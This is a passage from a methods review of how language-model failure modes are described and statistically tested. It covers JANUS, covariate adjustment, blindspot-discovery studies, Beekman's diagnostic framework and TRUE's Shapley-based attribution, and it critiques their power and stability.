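Zhong, Zhang and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 21 of the 3,296 findings their system produced, and kept 13. They chose these 21 partly because they expected them to pass, so we can infer little about the rest from this result.

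Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested descriptions of a language model's failures with a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question requires a long chain of lookups, and compares the model's error rates with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions to create decoys, which serve the same purpose as a random partition of the examples. For any threshold, it estimates the share of false finds:

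estimated share = (properties / decoys) × (decoys above the threshold) / (properties above the threshold)

With 10 properties and 200 decoys, if 6 properties and 8 decoys exceed a threshold, the estimate for that threshold is (10/200) × 8/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the properties that exceed this threshold on the other half of the questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

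Repantis and colleagues used it to examine Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about linked tables, which they wrote themselves, and on samples from two public benchmarks:

| Questions | Properties tested | Confirmed | Chance of a false report | Chance of confirming a real 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables (160) | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue (150) | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 (115) | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 3.8% |

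On the linked tables, the model got 65% of the questions with long lookup chains wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. Five of the six confirmed properties involved long chains, for example combined with an indirect question, so these five probably describe one failure mode. For the false-report column, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times and counted how often JANUS still confirmed a property. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same final check had a lower false-report rate, 1.4% to 1.6%, and found the same six properties, so the decoys had no advantage over the standard method.

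The simulations in the last column are more worrying. If a property raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, JANUS would miss it more than 90% of the time. With samples this small, the difference has to reach about 36 to 47 percentage points before JANUS confirms it 80% of the time. So the two empty results don't show that the model's errors on those benchmarks lack a pattern.

A single description chosen in advance is easier to test. By a standard calculation, about 340 questions, half of them with the property, would give an 80% chance of detecting the same 15-point difference at the 5% level. Most failure clusters contain far fewer cases, but researchers can have a language model write new questions with and without the property, much as Forge writes positive and negative tasks around a failure mode.

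### Descriptions that reflect something else

A description can predict errors on new data and still name the wrong cause. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give an example in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. Mentions of national parks help predict a speaker's party in the US Congress, but only because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. Holding out half of the speeches for validation wouldn't reveal this, because both halves contain the same imbalance.

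Failures can have the same problem. Suppose a model gets 40% of physics questions wrong but only 10% of history questions. "Mentions a unit of measurement" would then predict errors even if units caused none, because physics questions mention units more often. Xu and colleagues' solution is to subtract each subject's average from both the feature and the outcome:

adjusted value = value − average value in the same subject

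The regression then compares questions within the same subject, such as physics questions with other physics questions. It also gives more weight to rare groups, whose patterns would otherwise have little influence. In a test on two sets of US bill summaries with known differences, the method matched those differences with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.53 when the relevant topics were rare in one set, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary regression.

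This adjustment fails if a pattern reverses between groups, as when "unpredictable" is praise in film reviews but criticism in car reviews. For such cases, Xu and colleagues let each feature have a different weight in each group. This was the only method they tried that recovered reversed patterns. Both methods require researchers to name the relevant groups, so they can't correct for a difference that nobody has thought of.

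### What people concluded from error slices

Before language models wrote most descriptions, people wrote them by looking at groups of misclassified images. Two studies by an overlapping team examined how well this worked. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers on deliberately mislabelled images so that they knew where each classifier would fail. They then measured how many of these blindspots four methods found:

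| Method | Found in synthetic images | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The methods did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient definition of success there. The methods also found fewer blindspots when a classifier had several, often because they merged two blindspots into one group. A description of such a group would miss both causes or cover only one. On synthetic images, only 2% to 9% of the groups were false positives, but the researchers couldn't calculate this rate for photographs because a classifier may have real blindspots that they didn't plant.

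For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe groups of images on which an object detector did badly. The groups came from Domino, from PlaneSpot or from a random sample of errors. The researchers then found images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They could test 136 of the 180 descriptions. Descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more blindspots than Domino in the earlier benchmark, so success at recovering planted groups may not predict how useful a method is to people.

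The students marked which of the 20 images in a group matched their description. The number of matching images had almost no relationship with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms.

Plumb and colleagues had already given a likely explanation. If a classifier correctly recognises 90% of images of zebras with people, a method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Those images clearly show zebras with people, and the classifier got them all wrong, but "zebras with people" is still a bad description of where it fails. A language model that reads only the failures in a cluster can make the same mistake, which is a good reason to also show it similar successes, as ProbeLLM does.

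People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and for 75% of the algorithms' groups, at least one description differed from the others. A cluster can therefore suggest several hypotheses, and researchers should test the plausible ones instead of choosing the one that sounds best. *GH-ESD* (2025), a later method for object detectors, proposes failure patterns and then tests them statistically.

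### Symptoms, signs and failure patterns

A description also needs to separate what went wrong from why. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, borrows three levels from medicine:

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | A problem that anyone can see in the output | A summary leaves out important people |
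| Sign | Evidence that requires a test or tool | Attribution falls mostly on the opening sentences |
| Failure pattern | A recurring combination that suggests an explanation | The model relies on position as a shortcut |

By this standard, many categories in ErrorAtlas are symptoms. The same symptom can have several explanations. A model might leave people out of a summary because it ignored the end of the document or misunderstood how much detail to include.

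Beekman's workflow has six steps: notice unexpected behaviour, state what the model should do and form a hypothesis, choose tests, interpret the results together, refine the hypothesis with more tests, and settle on a failure pattern. Beekman guides the tests by distinguishing what a model should have learned from what it has actually learned. For example, a summariser should use the whole document, but tests may show that it relies on the opening.

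Beekman treats failure patterns as hypotheses rather than root causes, which is sensible because the evidence in the example is indirect. High attribution on the opening could just mean that the opening contains the most important information. A better test would be to take a person the summary left out and move their details to the opening. If the model relies on position, the new summary should mention that person.

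Beekman studied eight practitioners, who began with a baseline evaluation and compared several kinds of evidence, but struggled to interpret the output of explanation tools. The study did not test whether their diagnoses were right. The framework also sets no standard for how often a pattern must recur, or how much more common it must be in failures than in successes.

### Inserting and removing a failure mode

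*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes a more direct test as the last of its three levels of explanation. For this test, a failure mode must be a condition that people can recognise in the problem or the reasoning, and can insert or remove. It should also be minimal, so "the question is difficult" would not qualify.

One way to test an explanation of a single answer is to have a model write its reasoning as instructions, without intermediate values or the final answer. GPT-4o-mini then follows the instructions without seeing the original problem, using tools for arithmetic and matching rules. The explanation passes if this produces the correct answer. When GPT-4o-mini had solved a school maths problem correctly, its instructions passed 98% of the time on average. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, only 39% passed, because the instructions can't supply missing facts.

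Passing shows only that the instructions are sufficient to reach the answer, whether or not the model followed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 would presumably pass.

At the neighbourhood level, *TRUE* changes a problem's numbers, names or conditions and combines the reasoning from all the variants into one graph. A step's weight is the share of variants on which it can be carried out, or zero if the step is wrong. Yang built these graphs for five clusters from a maths benchmark and five from a general exam benchmark, with 10 to 20 problems in each cluster. A language model then used the graphs to predict how often the model under study would succeed.

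Yang scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The average penalty was 0.85 for maths and 0.97 for the exam questions, compared with 4.63 and 4.90 when the predictor saw reasoning only for the original problem. The graphs seem to have prevented very overconfident predictions without making the predictions especially informative, since always predicting a 50% success rate would score 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms.

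The third level covers a whole cluster:

1. GPT-4o-mini helps group problems that require similar reasoning.
2. For each wrong answer, a language model finds where the reasoning departs from a reference solution and describes a possible cause. The method merges similar descriptions, and Yang keeps five failure modes per cluster.
3. The method inserts these modes into problems that the model solved, and removes or simplifies them in problems that it failed. It recalculates the correct answer if an edit changes it.
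4. The model attempts the edited problems, and the method records its accuracy for different combinations of modes.

### Dividing the loss between failure modes

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 with neither of two failure modes, 0.60 with A, 0.80 with B and 0.30 with both. Together they cost 0.60, but A costs only 0.30 by itself and B only 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present. *TRUE* divides the total with Shapley values, which average a mode's effect over every order in which the modes could be added:

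| Order | Loss from A | Loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two averages add up to the full loss of 0.60. For any number of modes, *n*, the formula is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without mode *i* of [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the accuracy when the modes in S are present, and |S| is the number of modes in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modes in S come before *i*. Since v measures accuracy, the formula gives −0.40 and −0.20 in this example. Yang reports the scores of harmful modes as positive numbers, so those scores are best read as losses in accuracy.

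A single score doesn't show how A and B interact. A's score is 0.40, but removing A would raise performance by 0.30 on problems without B and by 0.50 on problems with B. The scores also depend on which modes are on the list. If one failure mode is listed under two names, and it lowers performance by 0.30 whether one or both names are present, each name gets a score of 0.15. That mode could then rank below a less harmful one that is listed only once.

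An exact calculation requires the accuracy for every combination of modes. Yang used only five modes because five have 32 combinations, while ten would have 1,024.

### How convincing the causal test is

Yang applied the test to six clusters, two each from benchmarks of maths, general reasoning and predicting what code does. The highest score in the prealgebra cluster was 0.37, for "area calculation", and the highest in the algebra cluster was 0.32, for "application of formulas". In the cluster on loops and recursion it was 0.27, for "unconditional update", and in the logical reasoning cluster it was 0.25, for "overlooking constraints". The highest scores in the other two clusters were 0.18 and 0.13.

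Some of these labels don't fit *TRUE*'s own definition well. "Area calculation" names a kind of problem without specifying what makes the model get an area wrong. Inserting it shows that the model does worse when it has to calculate an area, which could be due to a wrong formula, a misread diagram description or a multiplication error.

To test stability, Yang repeated the whole analysis on random subsets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems. The average Jaccard similarity between sets of failure modes was always at least 0.59. Two sets of five modes that share four have a similarity of 0.67, so most modes usually reappeared. This is encouraging, but broad labels like "application of formulas" could reappear in almost any maths cluster. Comparing modes from different clusters would show how much overlap comes from general labels alone.

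The rankings were less stable. Yang measured their stability with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Even with 40 problems, tau was only 0.33 to 0.44. If there are no ties, about 70% of pairs of modes kept the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This makes the scores a poor guide to which failure mode developers should fix first. With 20 problems, a single answer changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the small gap between the top two modes in logical reasoning, 0.25 and 0.22, could easily be noise.

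Using GPT-4o-mini to group the problems adds uncertainty, because a mode's score is an average over a cluster. Another model might group the problems differently, which could raise or lower a mode's score without any change in how the tested model reasons. Repeating the analysis with another grouping model would show how much the scores depend on that choice, and comparing the results with random groups of the same sizes would show whether the grouping matters at all.

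Choosing which problems to edit based on whether the model solved them can also make the edits appear to have an effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. If researchers select the problems it solved, its accuracy on them starts at 100% but would fall to about 70% on a second attempt, even without any edits. Its accuracy on problems it failed would rise for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this by running the unedited problems again and using the new results as the baseline.

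Finally, an edit may change more than the intended condition. Adding an area calculation also makes a problem longer and adds a step, and simplifying a failed problem could fix the failure whatever its cause. Even small edits need a comparison, as the paraphrased medical exam questions showed. For the prealgebra cluster, researchers could add an area calculation to some problems and a perimeter calculation of similar length to others. If both lowered accuracy by the same amount, the extra step would be a more likely cause than the area.
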